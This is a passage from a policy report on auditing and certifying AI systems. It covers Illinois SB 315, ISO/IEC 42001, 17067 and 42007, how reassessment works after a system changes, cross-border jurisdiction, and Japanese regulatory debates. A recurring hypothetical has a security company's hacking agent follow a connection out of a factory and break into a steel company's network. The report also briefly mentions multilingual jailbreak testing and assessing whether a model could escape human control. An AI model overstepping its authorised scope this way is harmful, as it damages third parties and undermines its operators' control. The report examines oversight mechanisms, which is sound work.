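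The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the payment depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to work on site or forbid it to copy anything. The audit report must describe the method, the information reviewed, any conflicts of interest and any important departures from the law, and must assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign it.

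These provisions remove the crudest incentive, a fee for a good result. But the auditor will still want the contract next year, which is the incentive Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat. An auditor who reports every departure from the law could lose the client to one who considers the same departures minor. SB 315 doesn't require auditors to be rotated or licensed, or a second team to recheck part of their work.

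The criteria also depend heavily on the developer. SB 315 covers catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. As with ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can report that a company ignored its own threshold, but perhaps not that the threshold was too permissive.

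Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still make the permitted redactions. They may therefore be in the same position as the British committee that asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. However, the law exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might sometimes get one.

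*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report, says that only the Attorney General can enforce the law's penalties of up to $3 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. An amendment specified that the law does not let private citizens sue, so an injured person in Elisabeth Schmitt's position would need another legal basis for a claim.

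### The shortage of standards and assessors

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have demonstrated competence. No such settled standards exist yet for audits of frontier developers.

In its September 2025 policy paper *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and estimates that they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up only a relatively small part of this market. The department forecasts that the market will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes the barriers to wider use of AI.

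The roadmap identifies a lack of agreed standards, which makes it hard for customers to tell a good assessment from a poor one. Assessors need a mix of knowledge about machine learning, law, ethics and auditing, and too few people have it. Companies are also reluctant to let assessors see their models and training data, and assurance firms have few opportunities to develop new methods with researchers and developers.

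The department's main proposal was to build an AI assurance profession. It planned to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assessors need, and guidance on what information clients should give them. Professional certification or registration could follow. The department also considered accrediting assurance firms and certifying their methods, but judged both premature while standards were unsettled. It announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026.

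A code of ethics and better training would help honest assessors more than they would restrain dishonest ones. Brundage and colleagues propose stronger supervision by an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body created by a 2002 law to oversee the auditors of American public companies. That body decides who may audit, investigates failures and imposes fines. The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on the quality of audits, which would be the closest equivalent to Gujarat's second measurements.

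Random assignment may have to wait until there are more auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, so a plant could be assigned an auditor it had never dealt with. But only a few organisations can now examine a frontier developer in any depth, so random assignment would often select one that the developer already knows.

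## Keeping an assessment valid when the system changes

Even an independent auditor examines a system only as it is at the time of the audit, and the system keeps changing afterwards. The company that trained the underlying model replaces it, the provider adds training, instructions, data or tools, and customers find uses that nobody tested. AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (Japan AISI) therefore doubts that one-off assessments, done separately for organisations, products and people, can keep up with AI services. How much of an assessment remains valid after a change depends on what the assessor examined.

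### Twelve months of the email program

Suppose the email firm gets its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in September 2026, with the sorting program in scope. That same month, an outside evaluator reports that the program put 80 of 10,000 urgent messages in the wrong queue, which just meets the firm's 1% limit. The first surveillance audit is due by September 2027.

In November the firm repairs a fault in the screen where shop staff read the sorted messages. It runs the 10,000 test messages through the repaired program. Each one goes to the same queue as before, so all the earlier evidence still holds.

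In January the developer of the language model withdraws it, and the firm switches to the successor. The evaluator's 0.8% figure now describes a program that no customer uses. The evaluator can reuse the test messages and the decisions two people made about where each one belongs, so repeating the test takes an afternoon. The new program misfiles 70 messages, down from 80, but 40 of the 70 are messages that the old program filed correctly. Many of the 40 are sarcastic, such as one thanking the firm for a battery that heats the whole kitchen. If the firm has used the same messages to adjust its instructions to the model, the new result understates the program's error rate, and the evaluator needs a fresh sample.

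In March a toy shop asks the firm to send all refund requests to a slow queue, and the firm adds two lines to that shop's instructions. A parent who wants a refund because a toy cut a child may now wait days. January's result no longer holds for this shop, though it still holds for the others.

In May the firm lets the program pay refunds of up to €50 by itself. The program sorts messages as accurately as before, so the evidence of its accuracy is still valid. But the original test assumed that customers had no reason to deceive the program, and the refunds now give some of them one. The firm needs a test with messages written to deceive the program, and its impact assessment, which considered only delays, is out of date.

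In July another shop starts forwarding job applications to the program to find out which ones to read first. Nobody has changed the software, but none of the test results cover this use. The firm may not know about it.

In September the firm keeps its certificate if it followed its own procedure for the changes it knew about, even though the evaluator's original report describes a program that went out of use eight months earlier.

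### Four rules for deciding when to reassess

Somebody has to decide in advance which changes call for a new assessment. The draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, a set of guidelines for designing conformity assessment schemes, leaves this to the scheme owner (ISO/IEC, 2025). Under the draft, a scheme's rules can include how far the assessed object may change before an assessor has to examine the changes, but the draft doesn't suggest a threshold. There are at least four approaches, and a scheme can combine them.

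The strictest option is to certify one named version, so that any change ends the certificate. Buyers then know exactly what the assessor tested, but even November's repair would require a new certificate. If two people each spend a minute on every message in a fresh sample of 10,000, one test takes 333 hours of work. A firm that released an update every week would need more than eight full-time employees just for testing. The rule also discourages repairs, because a firm that discovers a security hole has to choose between closing it and keeping its certificate. And the job applications would not end the certificate, because the version stayed the same.

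A scheme can instead require reassessment only after a substantial change, which saves money but needs a definition of "substantial". Suppose the scheme counts any update that raises the error rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. Five updates that each add 0.09 points would take the program from 0.8% to 1.25% without triggering a reassessment. Comparing each update with the version originally certified would prevent small increases from adding up unnoticed. But the error rate in a fresh sample of 10,000 messages typically varies by about 0.09 points by chance, so the evaluator could easily miss a change near the threshold. A simpler approach is to list the kinds of change that count, such as a new model, tool or use. That list would cover the changes in January, May and July, but probably not the two lines of instructions for the toy shop. The firm would also usually decide whether a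 change was on the list, and it would save money by deciding that it wasn't.

When updates are frequent, certifying the firm's process for making changes costs less than reassessing every version. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 already covers this process in general terms, but a scheme could be more specific. It might require the firm to test every new model on fresh messages, release it only if the top of the 95% range is below 1%, and call in an outside evaluator before adding a tool. The assessor would approve the procedure once and then check a sample of the records. However, outsiders may not have tested the version in use. If the procedure doesn't require tests with hostile messages, the firm could follow it fully and still release a system that pays refunds to fraudsters.

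The fourth approach is to monitor the system continuously and suspend the certificate when a measurement crosses a limit. The ISO/IEC draft allows for automated monitoring as an alternative to periodic checks. Suppose two people check 500 randomly chosen urgent messages every month, which takes about 17 hours of work, and the scheme suspends the certificate if 10 or more are in the wrong queue. A program that still has an error rate of 0.8% would average four errors per monthly sample. It would reach 10 in about 0.8% of months, so it would have roughly a 9% chance of an undeserved suspension in a year. If the error rate rose to 2%, the check would have only a 54% chance of catching it in any given month. A lower limit would catch the problem sooner but suspend more good programs, and the only way to improve both is to check more messages.

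Monitoring is the only one of the four that can reveal changes nobody announced. It might have revealed the job applications, if one had turned up in the sample. It depends on good records, and CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* covers how AI systems should log events. But the firm collects the data that could lead to it losing the certificate, so someone independent has to check them. Monitoring also suits only errors that people can tolerate for a while, which rules out the security company's hacking agent, because the first error it detects could be a real break-in.

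The email firm would probably do well to combine a certified process for ordinary updates, an outside test for new models, tools and uses, and a monthly sample. For the hacking agent, the cost of certifying each version seems easier to justify, at least when an update affects the safeguards.

Any such rule works only if the firm hears about changes that others make. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, the Japanese government's expert panels, want developers, providers and users to share information about risks, but only as much as is truly necessary, given the burden on companies and the need to protect trade secrets. A notice that a developer has replaced a model seems to fall within that limit.

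### The drafts of ISO/IEC 17067 and 42007

The current edition of ISO/IEC 17067, from 2013, covers product certification. The revision extends the standard to every kind of conformity assessment, including the certification of organisations and people. It contains only recommendations, including one to choose enough surveillance to keep the certificate valid and counteract any incentive to stop meeting the requirements, without paying for assurance that nobody needs. ISO/IEC note that this balance can determine whether anyone uses a scheme.

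An annex explains how one scheme can cover several objects, each with its own requirements and method, using docking services for pleasure boats as an example. That scheme certifies the service for three years, with yearly inspections and audits, and requires inspectors to hold personal certificates and certification bodies to be accredited. A scheme for the email program could likewise treat the firm, the program and the employees who check messages as separate objects, and reassess the program more often than the firm.

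The committees are basing ISO/IEC 42007 on ISO/IEC 17067 because of this flexibility, according to *令和8年度 第2回ISO上層委員会 報告会* (2026), a set of slides from the Japanese Standards Association. AI keeps learning and changing, so the committees want schemes that combine product certification with other kinds, such as management system certification.

ISO/IEC 42007 will guide people who design schemes for assessing AI systems, but it won't set a pass mark for any system. AIセーフティ・インスティテュート thinks assessors are unlikely to use it directly and expects progress to come from combining it with other AI standards. An early version, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), asks the scheme owner to identify the system, its intended use and the stages of its life that the assessment covers. The owner then chooses from 25 properties, such as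 accuracy, privacy and robustness. The 2024 version expects most owners to start with only a few. It also expects that properties will be dropped if nobody can turn them into requirements an assessor can check.

The 2024 draft suggests putting the system's unique identifier on the certificate, along with the uses it is and isn't intended for and the date by which the next assessment must be complete. With a list of excluded uses, the shop could have known not to run job applications through the program.

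However, the draft had a heading on updates but no guidance. The drafters wrote "Not sure how to tackle this" under the heading. They wondered whether to simply tell scheme owners to set their own rule, and whether a certificate could remain valid indefinitely unless the system got worse.

BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, a proposal for a companion standard, points out that ISO/IEC 42007 also does not define how to describe the system under assessment. The companion would require a description that includes the system's boundaries, purpose and operating context. After an update, nobody can settle whether May's program is still the one the assessor certified unless the original description specifies whether instructions and connected tools are part of the system.

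Neither standard is finished. ISO lists the revision of ISO/IEC 17067 as a final draft awaiting approval. ISS's *naSRPS EN ISO/IEC 17067:2023*, a Serbian catalogue entry for the European version, gives September 30, 2026 for the next step, but ISO does not appear to have published the new edition yet. ISO/IEC 42007 is at an earlier stage. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, dates it to August 2026 and gives November 3 as the end of public comment. DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, expects publication in late 2027, after which someone will still have to write schemes based on the standard.

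### Joint Certification

EY and Microsoft have proposed certifying organisations and systems together, an approach known as Joint Certification. AIセーフティ・インスティテュート explains the reasoning: organisations now use software and AI to carry out the controls in their management systems, so the controls are only as good as that software and AI.

Suppose, for example, that in the email firm's daily check of messages about fire or injury, a second program picks out the messages for an employee to read. Auditors of the management system would look for evidence that the employee read them. Under Joint Certification, an assessor following the rules for product certification would also test whether the second program finds messages that describe a fire without using the word "fire".

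This arrangement would also make changes easier to handle. When the firm switched language models in January, it would need new evidence about the program, but the assessment of its management could remain valid. The certification body might accept the firm's own retest because it had already checked that the firm tests properly. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 lets a scheme specify when to accept results from outside the assessment.

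EY and Microsoft wanted ISO/IEC 17067 extended to cover such schemes. Microsoft is active in both the committee on AI standards and the one on conformity assessment. A Microsoft employee in the American delegation and an Australian representative presented the idea to the AI committee in Vienna. Japan AISI sees the proposal's influence in the wider scope of ISO/IEC 17067 and in the decision to develop ISO/IEC 42007 alongside it, though there is no separate Joint Certification standard.

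The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 records a dispute over Joint Certification. Supporters considered certifying both the system and the organisation the strongest basis for trust. Some critics replied that many product schemes already examine the manufacturer's management system, so a new name would only confuse buyers. The drafters answered that such schemes may merely rely on the manufacturer having a certificate, whereas Joint Certification would examine the controls much more closely. Another criticism was that the draft gave ISO/IEC 42001 too much prominence, given the EU AI Act's own requirements.

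A more serious objection was that schemes shouldn't rely on management systems at all, because each organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks. Testing the product as well partly addresses this. But ISO/IEC suggest that scheme owners could take the product requirements from the controls in the annex to ISO/IEC 42001. Those controls don't include a maximum failure rate, so unless the scheme owner adds one, the security company could get a joint certificate for its hacking agent with the 1% limit it chose for itself.

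## AI supplied across borders: jurisdiction, mutual recognition and open models

A certifier can reassess a changed system only if whoever changed it cooperates, and in Japan that is often a foreign company. In February 2025, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 observed that foreign companies provide most of the generative AI used in the country, and argued that any rules should apply to them too. People in Japan can easily use foreign services over the internet, and exempting them could put domestic companies at a disadvantage. Because distance makes some foreign companies less likely to comply, the panels wanted the government to consider rules that expressly cover them. Officials could deal with a foreign company through its Japanese branch or representative, if it has one.

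Some companies have no such office. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, may have no dealings with Japan.

### One break-in, three kinds of supplier

Suppose the car parts maker wants an AI agent to search its factory software for security holes. It can get a foreign model in three ways:

- subscribe through the Tokyo subsidiary of a foreign developer
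- sign up on the website of a foreign service that has no staff or office in Japan
- pay a Japanese hosting company to run a foreign open-weight model on its own servers

In the second week, the agent follows a connection out of the factory and breaks into a steel company's network. Each case involves the same damage but leaves auditors and officials with different options.

| | Developer with a Tokyo subsidiary | Online service with no presence in Japan | Open weights on a Japanese host's servers |
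|---|---|---|---|
| Whom an auditor can examine | The subsidiary, and the parent company if it agrees | Nobody, unless the operator agrees | The host, including its filters and its copy of the weights |
| Whom an order can reach | The parent company, through the subsidiary | In practice, perhaps only the parts maker | The host, but not everyone else with a copy |
| What a certificate covers | Whatever part of the developer is in scope, possibly without the subsidiary | Whatever the operator put in scope, if it has a certificate | The host's management or its version of the system, but no other copies |

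The row on orders shows who an order could reach if the government had the power to issue one. Under the AI Promotion Act, the government can investigate and give guidance and advice, but companies have no duties backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). A Cabinet Office working group is now drafting such duties.

The Tokyo subsidiary may consist mainly of sales and support staff. An auditor who visits might find the parts maker's contract, its complaint about the break-in and the email that passed the complaint on to headquarters. The records of how the developer tested the agent's safeguards are probably at headquarters, so the auditor needs the parent company's consent, as METR needed Anthropic's. The subsidiary is more useful to a government, because it has an address, employees who have to answer letters, and income in Japan from which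 the state could collect a fine.

The online service has none of these. An evaluator can open an account and try to reproduce the break-in, but can't tell whether the operator has changed the model since. If the operator ignores a letter from Tokyo, officials can ask the parts maker to stop using the service. That protects the steel company but not the service's other customers. The government might also pressure app stores or payment companies, if it had a legal basis.

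### What changes when a Japanese company has the weights

The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on November 4. A Japanese host could download the weights and sell access to the model without contacting Moonshot.

This makes an auditor's work easier in some ways. The auditor can examine and retrain the model itself, and can compare digital fingerprints of the files to check whether the host is running the same weights an evaluator tested. Because the copy changes only when the host changes it, Moonshot can't replace the model overnight the way the email firm's supplier did in January.

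The host can also do some of the testing itself. Japan AISI (2026) has published an open-source tool that companies can use to evaluate the safety of AI systems they develop or run. A larger test platform is planned. Japan AISI's *JAI-Trust* (2026) requires that the platform be able to test downloadable models, models that a company has trained further, and models available only through a developer's interface. The planners point out that the platform couldn't test the last kind if users had to upload each model. They also want to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can tune a model to them. This is easier with a local copy, because testing a model through its developer's interface means sending the developer the questions.

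But the weights don't show how Moonshot trained the model. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. A Japanese evaluator could repeat the test to check the 81%, but would need the training data to check what Moonshot removed. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on such material, so testing the original weights doesn't set an upper limit on what modified copies can do.

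After the break-in, the host could switch the agent off or add a filter that blocks connections outside the factory. If a certifier then approved the filtered system, another company running the same weights without the filter couldn't rely on that certificate. An order to the host, or even to Moonshot, also couldn't recall copies that other people had already downloaded.

It is less clear who should be responsible for safety in this case. In its November 18 outline, described in a later 日本時事新聞 article, the working group prefers to put the duties on the company that supplies the AI service. It is cautious about imposing the same duties on a business that only incorporates AI whose safety the law already secures. If Moonshot offers no service in Japan, the host may be the first company in the chain that Japanese law can reach, although the host knows little about how Moonshot trained the model.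 At the group's first meeting, members also raised the problem of open-weight models whose developer is unknown.

### How a foreign certificate gains recognition

Suppose the developer with the Tokyo subsidiary has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an American certification body, and the parts maker's purchasing manager has never heard of that body or its accreditor. Under a mutual recognition agreement, accreditation bodies check each other so that the manager doesn't have to investigate either one.

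Accreditation bodies examine how their peers assess certification bodies, using ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Bodies that meet the standard can sign an agreement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. According to AIセーフティ・インスティテュート, ISMS-AC, the Japanese accreditation body that began with information security, joined the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC) in 2006 and the International Accreditation Forum in 2007. It later signed the agreement on information security management, and other signatories re-examine it regularly.

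No mutual recognition agreement covered AI management systems when Japan's AI Safety Institute reported in April 2026. At a meeting in the United Arab Emirates in July 2024, APAC's members had agreed to extend their arrangement to ISO/IEC 42001 certification once ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for certification bodies. ISO did so a year later, but the extension had still not started. ISMS-AC was preparing to join it, and some foreign accreditation bodies appeared to be preparing to sign.

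Worldwide recognition was less advanced. In October 2025, the International Accreditation Forum's technical committee met in Bangkok and left its successor to consider further whether to include AI management systems. That successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation, was formed in January 2026 when the forum merged with its counterpart for laboratories.

The American certificate is valid without an agreement, and the parts maker can accept it. The American accreditation body has signed the agreement on information security, but the other signatories have not checked whether that body can recognise a competent auditor of AI management.

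Once the accreditation bodies sign the agreement, the manager will have good reason to trust an American certificate as much as a Japanese one, but recognition provides nothing more. It doesn't make the security company's self-chosen 1% limit any stricter, and if the company left its hacking agent out of scope, the certificate still doesn't cover the agent. The agreement also doesn't oblige the Japanese government to accept a certificate as proof that a company obeys Japanese law.

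### The Common Criteria arrangement for IT security

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, governments already recognise each other's security certifications for IT products such as operating systems, smart cards and network devices, so a product certified in one member country doesn't need a second evaluation in another. The members are government organisations, which gives the arrangement more official weight than an agreement between accreditation bodies.

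A Common Criteria certificate refers to a *security target*, a document that describes the product and the security functions the manufacturer claims for it. The manufacturer can write its own claims or adopt a *protection profile*, a set of requirements for a type of product. A buyer can compare two network devices that meet the same profile, but ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent.

The certificate also states an assurance level from one to seven, indicating how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. Members are only required to recognise each other's certificates up to level two, unless the evaluators used a profile that members developed together. The more a result depends on the evaluators' skill and honesty, the less willing governments are to accept it from abroad without shared requirements. The same would probably be true of audits of frontier developers. A government might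 readily accept another country's check that a developer published a safety framework, but want its own people involved in deciding whether a model could escape human control.

The Common Criteria suit products that stay the same for some time. A bank can order 100,000 smart cards of the certified version and know what it will receive. The parts maker can't know that it will receive the certified version of an online AI service that changes every few weeks, and recognition by more countries wouldn't help.

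### When national institutes test the same model

Recognising a foreign assessment makes sense only if assessors in different countries would reach about the same result. National AI institutes have examined this by jointly testing models through a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Singapore's institute led one exercise, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, along with attempts to get around the models' safeguards. An AI model and human reviewers graded the answers.

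The participants' report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that the reliability of the grading varied between the AI grader and human reviewers. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, tougher tests of the instructions given to the AI grader, and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers.

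The two kinds of difference can together produce a misleading result. Suppose a model gives 40 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts in English and 50 to the same prompts in Japanese. If the AI grader detects 95% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% of those in Japanese, it will count 38 in English and 30 in Japanese. The model would then appear safer in Japanese, although it is less safe.

Finding no failures in English also gives little evidence about how a system behaves in Japanese. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 trials without a failure in English give an upper bound on the failure rate only for English prompts. Getting the same bound for each of ten languages takes 30,000 trials, and someone who knows each language has to check the translations and a sample of the grades.

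Translation is not enough for some questions. 関根 (2025), who works on a Japanese project to build safety benchmarks, includes data that depend on culture and data on regional issues such as the Senkaku Islands dispute. A foreign evaluator might not think to ask these questions, or might not recognise a bad answer.

In a later exercise, the institutes tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. They focused on the test methods instead of comparing models, because agent testing was still immature. This was sensible, but it left no settled procedure that one country could run and the others accept.

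Japan has a practical reason to want foreign test results, because its own institute is small. According to a comparison by Japan AISI, the Japanese institute has 31 staff, including people who also have jobs elsewhere. UK AISI had more than 200 in September 2025 and has privileged access to leading models. The American institute had about 30 in 2024, but it has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. If Japan's institute lacks similar access, it may have to rely on the other two institutes' findings.

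The G7 countries also favour using the network. 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, describes the chair's statement from their digital ministers' meeting on October 20, 2026. The statement recognises that the development, use and effects of frontier models cross borders. It also recommends drawing on existing work, including the network's evaluations, international standards and the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started under Japan's presidency in 2023.

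Under that framework, developers voluntarily report how they follow an international code of conduct. Nineteen organisations had published reports in April 2025, and 31 had in October 2026. The number of Japanese companies among them was seven on both dates. The common format makes the reports easier to compare across countries, but the developers write them themselves, so an outsider still has to check whether they are true.

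### What the companies asked for in November 2026

On November 11, 2026, the Cabinet Office working group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three American ones (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) about AI risks and the rules they considered necessary. The Cabinet Office did not publish the submissions from Sakana AI and OpenAI.

Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. According to 日本時事新聞, it supported clear rules and government supervision for developers of the most advanced models, with binding duties such as reporting serious incidents and publishing a risk report every six months. It wanted a single model evaluation and a single report to be accepted in every country. It also proposed that a report under the Hiroshima framework should count towards any legal reporting duty in Japan.

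A single evaluation would save a lot of work while there are so few qualified evaluators. The case for it is strongest for dangerous capabilities. If a model can break into a well-defended network in Ohio, it can probably do the same in Osaka, and a second country would gain little by testing this again from scratch. The case is weaker for safeguards, because the joint tests found that their strength varied between languages. Relying on a single evaluation also has a risk, since any dangerous ability the evaluator misses would be missed by every country.

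As a compromise, Japan could accept foreign test results where the question is the same everywhere and add tests in Japanese where it isn't. Governments could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so sharing test results wouldn't oblige Japan to adopt another country's limit on risk.

SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, wanted rules that work the same way wherever a company or its servers are located. Otherwise, it argued, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions in Japan. The expert panels made much the same argument in 2025, and a member of the working group had also warned that rules officials can't enforce abroad would mainly burden domestic companies. SB Intuitions competes with foreign developers and would benefit from equal treatment, but its point is still good. If only the Japanese host has to pay for safety tests,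 the parts maker has a reason to choose the foreign online service, which officials find hardest to reach.

Equal legal duties alone wouldn't solve this problem. The working group's outline would cover foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent. This would bring the online service under Japanese law, but officials would still need a way to make it comply.

Google advised against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a company releases its AI. It wanted incident reporting to fit with existing rules for reporting cyberattacks and to be limited to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to all companies, regardless of their size, their home country or whether their models are open-weight.

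A duty that starts after release can work reasonably well for an online service. If the parts maker's agent breaks into the steel company, the operator can correct the fault for every customer or withdraw the agent. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer keep the model out of other people's hands. If safety standards are to apply equally to open-weight models, as Google wants, some checks have to take place before release to be of much use. Those checks couldn't rely only on harm already done in Japan, because there wouldn't be any yet.

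All these proposals assume that companies will answer when the government asks for information. In 2025, the expert panels thought that even a law without penalties could have some effect on domestic and foreign companies by setting out their duties. But according to the working group's outline, some operators did not cooperate with a government inquiry under the AI Promotion Act. The outline doesn't identify the inquiry or the operators, so the operators may have been Japanese, foreign or both. It also doesn't give the number of companies that did cooperate, which makes it hard to judge how badly the voluntary approach failed. Still, it shows that officials can't count on every company to answer, even when they know whom to ask.

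## Japanese proposals up to the 2025 AI Promotion Act

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act does not create a certification scheme or require external audits, although participants in the discussions that led to it had suggested both. The expert report that guided the bill included a subsection on certification, but the experts did not recommend a law on it.

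### Early work on who should check AI

In July 2020 the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), which promotes the use of AI in industry, started a study group on AI governance. JDLA's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #5* (2021) defines governance as a system of management and evaluation by various actors. The group studied what forms such a system could take, but it could not require anyone to undergo a check.

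Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, who chaired the group and later joined the government's AI Strategy Council, opened its second phase in September 2021 with a talk about who manages and evaluates AI. According to JDLA's *「AIガバナンスとその評価」研究会（第Ⅱ期）第1回 開催報告* (2021), Ema described long supply chains as typical of Japanese industry. One company often sells to another, which then serves the consumer, so several companies help manage and evaluate the same AI. If a certifier examines only one of them, the rest of the chain remains unchecked.

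The economy ministry's 2021 and 2022 guidelines on AI governance were voluntary, as were the *AI Guidelines for Business* it issued with the communications ministry in April 2024. In February 2024, a working group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had outlined a law on responsible AI that would have placed compulsory duties on designated developers of large models.

### What the experts suggested in August 2024

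The AI Strategy Council and its AI Institutional Study Group, the government's two expert panels, held their first joint meeting on August 2, 2024. Their minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), record most of the members' opinions without naming the speakers.

One member had explained the voluntary guidelines to foreign companies, which turned their attention elsewhere once they heard there was no penalty for ignoring them. The member said that major companies did follow voluntary rules, but worried that conscientious companies might gain nothing by it, and suggested that third-party certification or subsidies could reward them. Another member also wanted a certification scheme with incentives, and wanted model developers to report regularly to the government.

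Another member suggested considering a duty to undergo audits by a suitable body when necessary, as a middle course between binding and voluntary rules. This member considered powerful general-purpose generative systems among the riskiest kinds of AI, but it is unclear from the minutes whether the duty would apply only to their developers.

Members also raised doubts about certification. One pointed out that AI advances much faster than other certified products, so a certificate could not guarantee much for long. The email firm's program had this problem when a change of language model made the evaluator's report out of date after four months. Another member, concerned about AI that screens job applicants, noted that certification takes place before a system is in use and wanted later checks as well. A third feared that companies would have to satisfy a different certification scheme in every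 country.

### What companies told the study group

The study group held hearings that September. On September 10, it asked the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks whether third-party checks of models and data could help its business. AI制度研究会 (2024) records that Preferred Networks was willing to cooperate if the assessor kept the company's internal information confidential. The company thought a scheme that reassured users could be constructive, but worried about the cost.

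In red teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ABEJA, another Japanese AI company, argued that disclosing the results was pointless without a common method and data set, because nobody could compare them. Red-teaming expertise was also concentrated in large companies such as OpenAI, so ABEJA asked for standards that smaller companies could meet.

Hironori Takamura, from the Japanese committee that works on international AI standards, was more concerned that Japan would fall behind. ISO/IEC 42001 was already available, and Takamura expected the rules for its certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, by the end of 2024. (ISO published them in July 2025.) Waiting for a domestic version of the standard before setting up accreditation and certification bodies would take time. Takamura also compared Japan with the EU, where lawmakers ask standards bodies to write standards that companies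 can use to meet the law's requirements. Japan had guidelines and took part in writing international standards, but its laws had no comparable link to those standards.

At the next hearing, on September 12, the telecoms company NTT told the study group that reasonable certification criteria were hard to set because they varied with how the AI was used. NTT preferred laws that prohibit specific things after cases of harm (AI制度研究会, 2024). It feared that a list of approved practices would in effect become excessive regulation.

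NTT's objection is hard to answer with a single certificate for all AI, as the 1% limit shared by the email firm and the security company shows. A scheme can set separate criteria for each use, but someone has to write and maintain them, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to list.

Microsoft proposed a way for the government to find out about the most dangerous models without certifying them:

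1. A developer would have to notify the government about a very high-risk model. For now, the amount of computation used to train it would determine which models counted.
2. Companies that provide the computing infrastructure would need a licence.
3. Because these companies can see how much computation a customer uses, they could check whether the customer had notified the government.

Officials would learn from this that a powerful model existed, but they would still need an evaluator or auditor to find out whether it was safe. Microsoft acknowledged that computation might become a less useful measure as smaller models improve.

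After the hearings, some members wanted certification to turn large companies' elaborate procedures into something smaller companies could follow, even without specialists. Others thought it more urgent to collect examples of actual harm. One said that certification, penalties and blacklists were all possible, but that collecting cases was the hardest part.

### The interim report's proposal

AI戦略会議 and AI制度研究会 published a draft of their interim report on December 26, 2024, and adopted the final version on February 4, 2025. The report begins with evidence that people are uneasy about AI. In an international survey, 13% of Japanese respondents believed that current rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share among the 17 countries surveyed. About 77% thought AI needed regulation.

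In another survey, 620 people who were undecided or reluctant about using generative AI chose what would make them want to use it. About 22% chose a system for properly monitoring and auditing how AI is used. Being able to tell facts from false information and having rules on data privacy and leaks were equally popular answers. Respondents could choose several answers, so it's unclear how many would have started using AI because of audits alone. The question also didn't specify who would do the auditing, or whether they would examine the model, the company or its customers.

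The panels say voluntary safety evaluations and third-party certification are one effective way to improve safety. They treat certifying AI systems differently from certifying organisations.

Under the proposal, developers, providers and users who understand the risks are expected to do most of the assessment of AI systems themselves, with evaluation tools and experts from inside or outside the organisation. Third-party certification would follow only if someone established a useful scheme. Consumers and companies new to AI could then use certificates to identify safer systems and suppliers.

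The panels are more positive about certifying how organisations govern their use of AI than about certifying AI systems. An organisation can assess its own arrangements or use a third-party scheme, and the panels think such schemes could promote safe use and strengthen Japan's AI industry. This difference makes sense because ISO/IEC 42001 already existed for organisations, while work on certifying AI systems was at an early stage. But the report doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, and says only that ISO and others were considering both kinds of certification.

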